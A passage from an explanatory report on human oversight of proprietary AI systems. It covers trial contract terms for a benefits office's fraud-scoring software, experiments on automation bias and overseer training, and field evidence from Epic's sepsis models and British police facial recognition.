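- She sees the exact scores for the live cases. The office can also run a fixed number of archived and invented applications, enough to repeat the main tests after an update.
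- The licence expressly allows her to vary the inputs and study the results, which removes any doubt under trade secrets law.
- The provider states which version is under test and does not change it without notice. Updates after the trial come with a description of their likely effects and time to retest before they go live.
- The provider discloses the accuracy measures it used, how it tested the software, what it designed the software to optimise, and where it knows the software does badly. It can mark this information as confidential, but the caseworker may read it.
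- The provider does not train the software on the test cases.
- The office sets the results that would make it reject the software before the trial begins, and can then leave without paying for the full licence.
- The office owns the results. It can share error rates and known weaknesses with its staff, the authority and other towns, but keeps anything that would reveal the formula confidential.

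The provider will probably object most to the last term, because a poor result in one town could cost it sales in others. A fair compromise would give the provider a few weeks to correct factual errors and point out passages that reveal a trade secret, but no veto over sharing the error rates. If a town accepted a complete ban on sharing results, every other town would have to discover the same faults at its own expense.

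Another likely objection is the cost. During the trial, the provider has to answer the caseworker's questions and maintain an old version of the software, which may cost more than a sale to a single small customer is worth. If forty towns bought the software together, they could share one large statistical test, and each would need only a shorter local trial for its own caseworkers.

The office should put these terms in its call for tenders. Every bidder can then include the trial in its price, and the office can turn down bidders that refuse the trial. After the two sides sign the contract, EU procurement law limits how far they can change it, and the provider has much less reason to agree to changes.

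## Experiments on what helps overseers catch errors

A good contract gives the caseworker time with the software, but it can't guarantee that she will notice when a score is wrong. Researchers have tried to make people better at this by showing them how a system works, which threatens a trade secret, and by letting them practise with it until it fails, which does not.

### Seeing the formula

The most direct evidence on disclosure comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 Americans recruited online. Participants guessed what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a simple model that added up an amount for each feature. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000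 for each bathroom.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that worked without the model. All participants practised on ten ordinary apartments, learning the real price after each guess, and then priced twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 to its price for the two extra bathrooms.

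People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Seeing a formula that used only two features helped people predict the model's output. But it didn't make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to accept its predictions.

Three more experiments tested this result:

- With prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country, 750 new participants behaved in much the same way.
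- Another 1,000 people wrote down their own prices for all twelve apartments before they heard about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't.
- In the last experiment, with 800 people, half saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse. With it, the researchers found no significant difference.

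Among people who got no warning, the test statistics from the last experiment imply a modest gap, a little over a third of a standard deviation, between those who saw the formula and those who didn't. If we paired people at random from the two groups, the person who hadn't seen the formula would correct the model more in about 60 of every 100 pairs.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in a formula overload people with information, so they overlook an unusual number of bathrooms. The effect of the warning fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, a list of weights beside every score could distract the caseworker from a strange payslip. Deciding the claim before she sees the score, as she does in a silent trial, may protect her from this distraction.

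In three of the four experiments, everyone practised with the model first, so these experiments also come close to testing what disclosure adds to practice. Disclosure didn't help people catch large mistakes, and sometimes made them worse at it. But practice didn't help much either. In the first two experiments, people who had the model's help priced the real apartment with a spare bathroom worse than people who had no model. They had practised on ten ordinary apartments and learned to rely on the model without seeing where it failed.

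The formula was very useful to the researchers themselves, because they could see that the model overvalued bathrooms and so knew which apartments it would misprice. They point out that finding such cases would have been harder with a black box. This suggests a compromise for the benefits office. Whoever plans the trial could read the formula under a confidentiality agreement and choose difficult claims, and the caseworker would work through them without seeing the formula.

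### Getting reasons for an output

A provider may offer explanations of its system's outputs even if it keeps the formula secret, but such explanations have a mixed record. Griesel and Matschak report that a 2021 study by Andreas Fügener and colleagues found explanations made people's decisions less accurate, though they don't say by how much. They add that AI advice in general made people in the study more accurate as a group, but their answers grew more alike and they lost some of their individual knowledge. In the benefits office, the caseworker's knowledge of the cannery could be lost in this way.

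In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people and an AI system classify items together. The pair did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which items to pass to the person, but not when the person chose which items to pass to the AI. This raises doubts about the AI Act's approach, which leaves the overseer to decide when to disregard the system.

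Explanations may help with that choice. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, people who first received an explanation of an AI system's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they handed work to the system more often and with better results. The benefit appeared mainly when the explanation revealed that the system reasoned differently from them, which made them less overconfident. This is the best experimental evidence here for telling the caseworker something about the logic. It doesn't show that she would catch more wrong scores, but it supports giving her a general account before she starts work, which a provider can write without revealing the exact weights.

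An explanation can also be wrong. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, in *Don't Be Fooled*, call the resulting harm a "misinformation effect" and note that few studies have examined it. The risk matters more when the overseer can't compare the explanation with the model. But if the software's explanation for a high score is a recent move, she can at least test whether entering an earlier move date lowers the score.

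### Practising with a system that fails

Research on practice is older and comes largely from industrial automation. In the 2000s, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology adapted an existing simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system for their experiments. The simulated system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The operator could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, but had other tasks to do at the same time.

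In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on this system and kept the results of 23. All were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked.

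Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and failed to raise an alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 percent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The first group learned more from this failure than from the warning. When the aid missed another fault later, 22 percent of them overlooked it, compared with 18 percent of the second group.

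But the training helped students only with alarms that failed to sound. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which the aid gave false diagnoses. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more carefully than people who had only been warned, but they were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault. The caseworker would therefore need to practise on both kinds of failure. If she sees only honest families with high scores in the trial, she may learn to doubt flags but still accept a forged payslip because the score is low.

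A larger experiment by the same institute found that early failures did make participants less likely to follow a false diagnosis. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, trained 88 engineering students over two days to find and repair faults on their own, then gave them the aid. They varied whether the aid made a mistake at the start of the session, and whether it then gave five or twenty correct diagnoses before the final, false one.

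Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail followed the false diagnosis (about 20 percent), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5 percent). With so few errors, the true difference could plausibly be from 3 to 29 percentage points. The number of correct diagnoses the aid gave between the earlier failure and the false diagnosis made no significant difference, so the benefit lasted through at least twenty correct diagnoses, which took about two hours.

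Students who had seen the early failure checked only slightly more than those who hadn't. In the groups that worked for two hours, they looked at 97 percent of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, while the others looked at 92 percent. Of the eleven students who followed the false diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed, but four of those five apparently hadn't taken in the readings, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of which files the caseworker opened would therefore be poor evidence that she had checked them.

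These results suggest that experiencing failures in training helps, although some people will still follow a wrong output afterwards. They seem to conflict with a well-known review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that simple practice can't overcome complacency, the failure to monitor a machine properly, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners. But practice with an aid that fails is different from practice with one that always works, and an error rate of 4.5 percent means that training reduced automation bias without fully preventing it.

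### Teaching people where a model fails

A test phase could also teach the caseworker which kinds of case the software tends to get wrong. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this without using the inner workings of the model. For each case, the method needs the right answer, the AI's answer, the answer of a person working alone, and whether a person who saw the AI's answer relied on it. It looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words, such as "clear highways at night".

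The training turns each group into a short lesson. The trainee answers an example with the AI's help and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description of the whole group, how well people and the AI do on it, and advice on whether to use the AI there. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this by asking people whether blurred photographs of roads showed a traffic light. They recruited 50 participants online for each condition, and each participant judged 20 images per condition. The AI was right 79 percent of the time.

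| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| Person with AI, after the lessons | 82.6% |
| Person with AI, after simpler practice with feedback | 80.4% |
| Person with AI, after the lessons, with advice on screen | 79.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons, with advice on screen | 81.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without them, which removed about a quarter of the errors. Based on the standard errors, the true gain was probably between 2 and 9 points. People also took about 6 seconds per image instead of 8. None of the other forms of help produced a statistically significant gain.

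Everyone in the study, trained or not, first received a card listing the AI's purpose, its training data, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image. Good instructions for use would give a caseworker roughly the same information. The experiment therefore suggests that lessons can add something to a manual, and a benefits office should care about this comparison between a manual with lessons and a manual alone.

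It is less clear that the descriptions caused the gain, because training with them and training without them differed by only 2.2 points in accuracy, which could easily be chance. Mozannar and colleagues argue that familiarity with the task wasn't the only cause, because practice without the descriptions didn't raise accuracy significantly. Plain practice with feedback may still account for much of the gain.

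In a second task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model that is now long out of date. The lessons did not improve their scores, which were 75.0 percent with the model's help alone and 74.4 percent with lessons as well. Showing advice on the screen without lessons seemed to lower scores, to 69.8 percent, though this could have been chance. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons didn't help because the model was far better than people working alone, who scored 53 percent, and because its explanations often indicated uncertainty, so people already had a clue about when to doubt it.

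This makes it hard to predict how lessons would affect the caseworker. She is in a better position than the people in the question task because she can check a claim herself and often knows more than the software. A score also comes without any statement of uncertainty. Both points suggest that lessons could help her, but none of these experiments tested lessons on fraud scores.

The silent trial would supply some of the data for such lessons: her own decision and the software's score for every application. The office would also need the correct answers and a record of when she relies on the scores. It could collect that record only in the later stage, when she sees the scores. 300 claims would reveal only the broadest patterns, whereas Mozannar and colleagues had 10,000 images. The office could add its archive, or several towns could combine their results and write the lessons together.

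A supervised test phase shouldn't leave a caseworker to work out the software's error patterns alone. In a 2022 study summarised by Mozannar and colleagues, participants had to describe in their own words where an AI system did badly. The researchers had built the system, so they knew the correct answers. Only half of the participants got them right, and that half went on to perform significantly better than the rest. A caseworker who finishes the trial with a wrong theory about the software may be no better off, so someone should compare her notes with the results.

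### AI agents

Newer experiments look at AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own instead of producing one score, so an overseer may have many actions to follow. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, an agent that breaks its work on a spreadsheet into steps the user can inspect and change along the way. Sixteen people tried both PISTA and an ordinary agent. With PISTA they found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed, and they understood the task better.

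This result favours openness and seems to contradict the apartment experiments. But the users saw the agent's steps, not the underlying model's calculations. A provider could often show those steps and keep the model secret, unless the way the product divides up a task is itself valuable. Users could also step in at each stage, so the study can't separate the benefit of seeing the steps from the benefit of taking part, and its sample of sixteen people is very small.

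People may not know how well they are overseeing an agent, even when they have experience with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of twelve people's everyday use of AI. They could describe occasions when they had stopped overseeing it properly, but they often hadn't noticed at the time. The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes flawed with no outward sign. The hidden flaws matter most for oversight, because people can notice a crash without an overseer. If people don't notice their own lapses, the office can't rely on asking the caseworker whether she is alert.

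Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that testing before deployment can fully prepare anyone for an agent, since nobody can list all the sequences of actions it might take. They also argue that people who approve one request after another stop reading them, and that people who leave a task to a machine for long enough get worse at it. Their position paper draws on other people's research and doesn't measure how fast this happens, but it gives the office a reason to keep the caseworker deciding some claims without the software after the trial ends. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue.

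### Students, strangers and short sessions

Most of this evidence comes from people unlike the caseworker. The apartment and traffic-light experiments paid online participants a few dollars, and the spacecraft experiments used engineering students with at least a day of training. None of them had years of experience in the job, a queue of claims, or claimants who needed the money for rent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the field because most experiments use artificial checking tasks and measure oversight indirectly.

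The experiments were also short. Reichenbach and colleagues followed people for about two hours after the early failure, and Mozannar and colleagues tested people right after the lessons. The benefits might fade before the software makes its next serious mistake.

None of these studies directly compares disclosure with practice. That would take four groups of caseworkers, all given the manual. One group would get nothing else, another would see the formula, a third would practise on cases that include failures, and the last would do both. All four would then look for the same wrong scores. If practice alone worked as well as practice combined with seeing the formula, providers would have a strong argument for secrecy. If it worked much worse, the argument that a test phase can replace disclosure would be seriously weakened. Towns that buy software jointly could run this experiment if the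 supplier let some of their staff see the formula in confidence.

### Measuring the caseworker

Until someone does, the office can at least measure how well its own caseworker catches errors. A checklist would take less effort, but a typical item on the checklist Langer and colleagues imagine is that the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI too much. The students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned would have met that requirement, yet 80 percent of them overlooked the first missed alarm.

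A measurement of how well overseers catch errors has to count false alarms as well as hits. Suppose the organisers take 100 old claims that the software scored correctly and whose outcomes the office knows. They change 20 of the scores, giving ten honest households a high score and ten proven frauds a low one. A caseworker who hasn't seen the files reads each one with its score and accepts or rejects the score. Rejecting a changed score is a hit, and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm.

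Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A caseworker who rejects scores at random has a *d*′ of 0, however many she rejects. The table compares a caseworker's result before the test phase with two possible results afterwards.

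| | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test phase | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 1.28 |
| Afterwards, if she has learned to tell good scores from bad | 16 (80%) | 8 (10%) | 2.12 |
| Afterwards, if she has only become more suspicious | 16 (80%) | 32 (40%) | 1.09 |

She catches 16 of the 20 errors in both later cases, so a report that gave only the hits would make them look equally good. In the last row, though, she has just started rejecting more scores, right or wrong. This is a real danger with training that exposes people to failures, because a caseworker who distrusts every score gets no benefit from the software. Reichenbach and colleagues found that one early mistake sharply reduced trust in the aid. After fifteen correct diagnoses, trust was still lower than among students who hadn't seen a mistake.

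More suspicion can still be the right choice. If a wrongly delayed payment makes a family lose its home and an extra check takes the office half an hour, the office may accept more false alarms on high scores. It should decide this beforehand and tell the overseer, who otherwise has to guess how cautious to be.

The organisers should report high and low scores separately, because the students' training carried over so little from one kind of failure to the other. They should also ask the overseer what is wrong with each score she rejects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) focuses on how people locate and define the errors of computer-using agents, and the same issue arises with fraud scores. If she rejects a score of 90 because she dislikes the landlord, when the real problem is a misread payslip, she is right only by luck.

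Twenty planted errors are too few for firm conclusions about one person, and an improvement from catching 10 to catching 16 could still be partly luck. The office can pool the results of several caseworkers to judge the training, and use individual results mainly to see what each person needs to practise. It could also compare oversight arrangements, as Langer and colleagues suggest. For example, half the staff might decide each claim before seeing the score, while the other half see it from the start.

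The office should repeat the test some months later, during a normal working week and with new files, because the old ones would partly test her memory. If her hits have fallen from 16 to 11 and her false alarms haven't changed, she needs another round of practice with failures, even if the software is the same.

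## Field studies of secret systems already in use

Experiments on oversight last hours or days. Records of systems already in use show how long a fault can go unnoticed and what users do once they know about it. These records are especially detailed for two secret systems, a model that predicts sepsis in American hospitals and the facial recognition software used by British police.

### Epic's first sepsis model

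Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model to help hospitals recognise sepsis quickly. It gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, updated the score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when it passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, though Epic kept it proprietary and nobody outside the company had properly evaluated it.

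*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues, compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

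With the threshold set at 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or two-thirds. It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, 18 percent of the total, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Perhaps most discouragingly, it identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics, and its alerts added little for most of the other sepsis patients it caught.

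Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and attributed the different results to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital that had only Epic's AUC could not have known how Epic defined sepsis.

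Evaluations elsewhere, including one in two emergency departments by Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), also found that the model distinguished poorly between patients. The AUC in these studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order reflects a suspicion they already have.

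### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a revised model that replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees and could adapt to a hospital's own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Outside researchers cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic as their source for these figures, which suggests that customers may learn about a proprietary model through private conversations with the vendor.

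The first large independent test across several health systems came four years later. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients.

The new model was clearly better. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old model. Epic's own figures for the new model were about right, though they understated its performance at two of the four sites.

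But a hospital still couldn't rely on one number for the whole country. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. The model seemed to do worst at specialist hospitals, where patients have more complicated illnesses and sepsis tends to start later in the stay.

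Disclosure and local testing can complement each other. Epic tells hospitals that the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. The warning is useful, but its importance depends on how quickly a hospital runs its blood tests. This gap covered 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan, a figure Epic could not have put in a manual.

False alarms remain a problem. The AUC above measures the model's performance over a whole stay, but a nurse has to respond to one score at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*, by researchers at Tufts, reports that the new model's AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by individual prediction. About 14.5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, but only 4 percent of high scores were correct when judged individually. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts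 to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next twelve hours.

The researchers also point out a weakness in testing a system that is already running. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used those same orders to identify sepsis. The model may have looked more accurate because doctors reacted to it. Running both models silently would have avoided this, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not turn them off. The number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, which suggests that the distortion was small.

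Hospitals were slow to act on what they learned. All four health systems used the original model for live alerts until they switched to the new one. Michigan, one of the four, switched in late 2024, three years after its own researchers had published their results. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Live facial recognition in South Wales

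In May 2017, South Wales Police began using live facial recognition at large public events. Cameras filmed everyone who passed, and a program called NeoFace Watch, from the Japanese company NEC, compared their faces with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity between two faces met a threshold, the program raised an alert. A police officer, the overseer in this case, then compared the pictures and decided whether colleagues should approach the person.

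Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed that the cameras had filmed him near a shopping street in 2017 and at a defence exhibition in 2018. He challenged the force in court and lost, but won on appeal in August 2020, when the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. The one that concerns secrecy involved the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider in advance how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

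Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, explained that a facial recognition program can make more mistakes with a group that is under-represented in its training data. Jain said that to check for this, the force would need to know at least how many men and women and how many people of each race the data contained. The force did not know, and an NEC manager testified that the company could not release the exact makeup, scale and sources of the data because they were commercially sensitive. The manager said the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but Jain replied that this was not enough to rule out bias.

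The force offered its own statistics instead. One of its officers had reviewed 290 alerts, 82 of them correct and 208 false. White north Europeans accounted for 98 percent of the correct alerts and 98.5 percent of the false ones, and the officer concluded there was no sign of bias.

The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning because the officer didn't know who had walked past without causing an alert. The software had deleted their data at once, as a privacy safeguard. Only about three of the 208 false alerts involved someone who was not a white north European, but the rate of false alerts for such people depends on how many were in the crowd. It would be about half the rate for everyone else if they made up 3 percent of the faces, and about three times the rate for everyone else if they made up half a percent.

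Of the alerts for women, 82 percent were false, compared with 66 percent for men, which should have prompted more questions. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the alerts were independent. They weren't, because a number of the false alerts matched the same two women on the watchlist, who were what the industry calls "lambs", people whose faces are so ordinary-looking that they are easily matched to others.

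### What the equality duty required

The Court of Appeal held that the force had broken the law by never trying to find out whether NeoFace was biased. The court had no evidence of bias and did not find that there was any. NEC's wish to protect its data might be understandable, but it "does not enable a public authority to discharge its own, non-delegable, duty".

The force also argued that a person checked every alert. The court found this insufficient, partly because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying a stranger. The force was still running a trial, but the court thought this gave a public body more reason to gather information, either beforehand or during the trial.

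In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see the central question as whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm for discrimination. The judgment puts much of that work on the government, but it doesn't require the supplier to open its training data. The police force could have satisfied itself "directly" or through "independent verification", which would seem to include an outside test of the software's errors. A town in Britain that buys fraud software therefore can't use the provider's trade secrets as an excuse, but it can meet at least part of its duty by testing the software.

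### The National Physical Laboratory's tests

That kind of test came three years later, when the National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, evaluated NeoFace for the police. The evaluation covered live cameras, searches with old images, and photographs that officers take on their phones. For live cameras, it found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, although differences appeared at lower thresholds. The laboratory measured these errors without the facts about the training data that Jain had thought necessary to confirm bias.

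It then used the same photographs to test a different program, made by the German company Cognitec. British police forces use this program to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer enters a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the program returns the most similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The laboratory added photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras but also some teenage police cadets, to about 180,000 real custody photographs, which were divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. Black-box access was enough because the laboratory needed only the search results.

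Without a threshold, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if the person being searched for is not in the database. The table shows how often the program found the right person at each threshold, and how often it returned a false match when the person wasn't in the database.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
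|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, all groups | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| False match, white men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False match, white women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False match, Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| False match, Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False match, Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
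| False match, Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was almost a hundred times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the program then found 98 percent of Asian people, 91 percent of white people and only 87 percent of Black people. This gap matters if the police are trying to identify a missing person or a body.

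A false match mostly harms the person whose old custody photograph comes up, since that person may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated how these false matches would be distributed if the police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. In its arrest figures, Black women made up about 1 percent of the people arrested in the six groups, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 9 percent of the top false matches.

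Error rates in police work could be quite different. The volunteers' photographs were sharper than most security footage, and the real database is about a hundred times as large, which gives each search many more chances to find a lookalike. The laboratory also didn't test the officers who review the matches, so its figures don't measure human oversight.

### What the police did with the results

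The Home Office, the British interior ministry, published the findings on 4 December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) says that the program is more likely to return wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also says that the program finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the threshold the police use, but it doesn't give that threshold. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

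Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (2025), report that police chiefs had known about the technology's bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 percent. The council reversed its decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

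The police chiefs therefore had the knowledge that oversight requires and a remedy that worked. They abandoned the remedy because it made the tool less useful. A benefits office could easily do the same if a fairer threshold halved the number of frauds it caught.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did not know about the bias either until the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The statement called it "disappointing" that nobody had mentioned the bias earlier, despite the ICO's regular meetings with the Home Office and police. Cognitec's trade secrets did not cause this delay, because the results belonged to the government. Four police and crime commissioners, who are elected or appointed to hold forces to account, complained of a "concerning in-built bias" (Preston, Lowe and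 colleagues, in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*).

Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database ran version 5.5 while the current version was 5.9, and the company said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. If so, the Home Office could have avoided some of the false matches by updating, but the laboratory's report covers only the old version.

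The Home Office bought a new algorithm and said police could use it at settings with no significant differences between groups. It also reissued training and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), reports that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead, not evidence. Others acted on matches without enough further checks, or searched with blurred images.

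Police ran 291,341 searches on old images in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). If this share is comparable with the earlier ones, police were still using a permissive threshold.

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). In November 2026 the government announced new laws on police facial recognition and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

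### Years of use before a test

In both countries, testers found serious faults without access to the secret algorithm. They also found them late.

| System | In use from | Independent results |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | 2018 | 2021 |
| Epic's second sepsis model | 2022 | 2026, across several health systems |
| NeoFace in South Wales | 2017 | 2023 |
| Police National Database, after an upgrade | 2021 | 2024 for police chiefs, 2025 for the public |

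The hospitals could have been much quicker. At the rate of admissions in the Michigan study, three months would have produced about 11,000 stays and more than 700 cases of sepsis, enough to estimate the share of missed cases to within about four percentage points. Michigan had the scores and the patient records all along, so the main obstacle was the work of analyzing them.

South Wales Police had a harder problem because it could count false alerts but could not learn the ethnicity of everyone who had walked past the cameras. Studying the 290 alerts more carefully would not have supplied that information. Comparing false alert rates between ethnic groups required a laboratory test with volunteers and a large set of custody photographs.

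The tests also left causes unexplained. The National Physical Laboratory measured how much worse Cognitec's program did with Black women but did not establish why. The cause could have been too few Black women in the training data, as Jain's evidence about other programs suggests, or something else in the design. Researchers have a better idea of what went wrong with Epic's first model, but they write only that the use of antibiotics and the choice of labels "may have contributed". The police could raise a threshold without knowing the cause, but only the developer could repair the model.

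### Whether disclosure would have been quicker

Openness would plausibly have exposed the sepsis model's faults sooner. A doctor who read that antibiotics raised the score might have seen the problem in minutes, and a statistician would have asked about the billing codes. The role of antibiotics and billing codes in the model is much less sensitive than the formula itself.

The argument is weaker for facial recognition. South Wales Police could not have learned the program's error rate from even a complete list of NEC's training photographs, and somebody would still have had to test it. If the list had included few Black women, the force might have ordered that test earlier. But the Home Office already had a similar warning about the national database. According to Wilding and Boffey, its own tests in 2022 had found more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial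 groups, yet the wider findings took three years to reach the public.

Field studies can't settle what difference secrecy makes, because nobody observed the same hospitals or police forces with an open system. They also include only faults that somebody found and reported, so they leave out secret systems with faults no one has tested for, and open systems whose users spotted the problem on the first day and never wrote about it.

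A better study would compare many similar systems, some open and some secret, and record how long each fault lasted. The results could still be misleading, because a company that is confident in its model may be more willing to publish it. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to plant the same faults in both kinds of system, or persuade a provider to open its model to some customers and not to others.

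## Reports from trial runs before live use

Some organisations test an AI system before anyone relies on it. Medicine has a growing literature on these trials, and hospitals usually begin by running the system silently. Other names for a silent trial include "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), and some hospitals call it "shadow mode".

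### How hospitals run a silent trial

The hospital first freezes the model, so that it tests the version it would later use. It then connects the model to its live records or images, and the model makes a prediction for each new patient who qualifies. The hospital stores these predictions but keeps them hidden. Later, it compares them with what happened to the patients and decides whether to go ahead.

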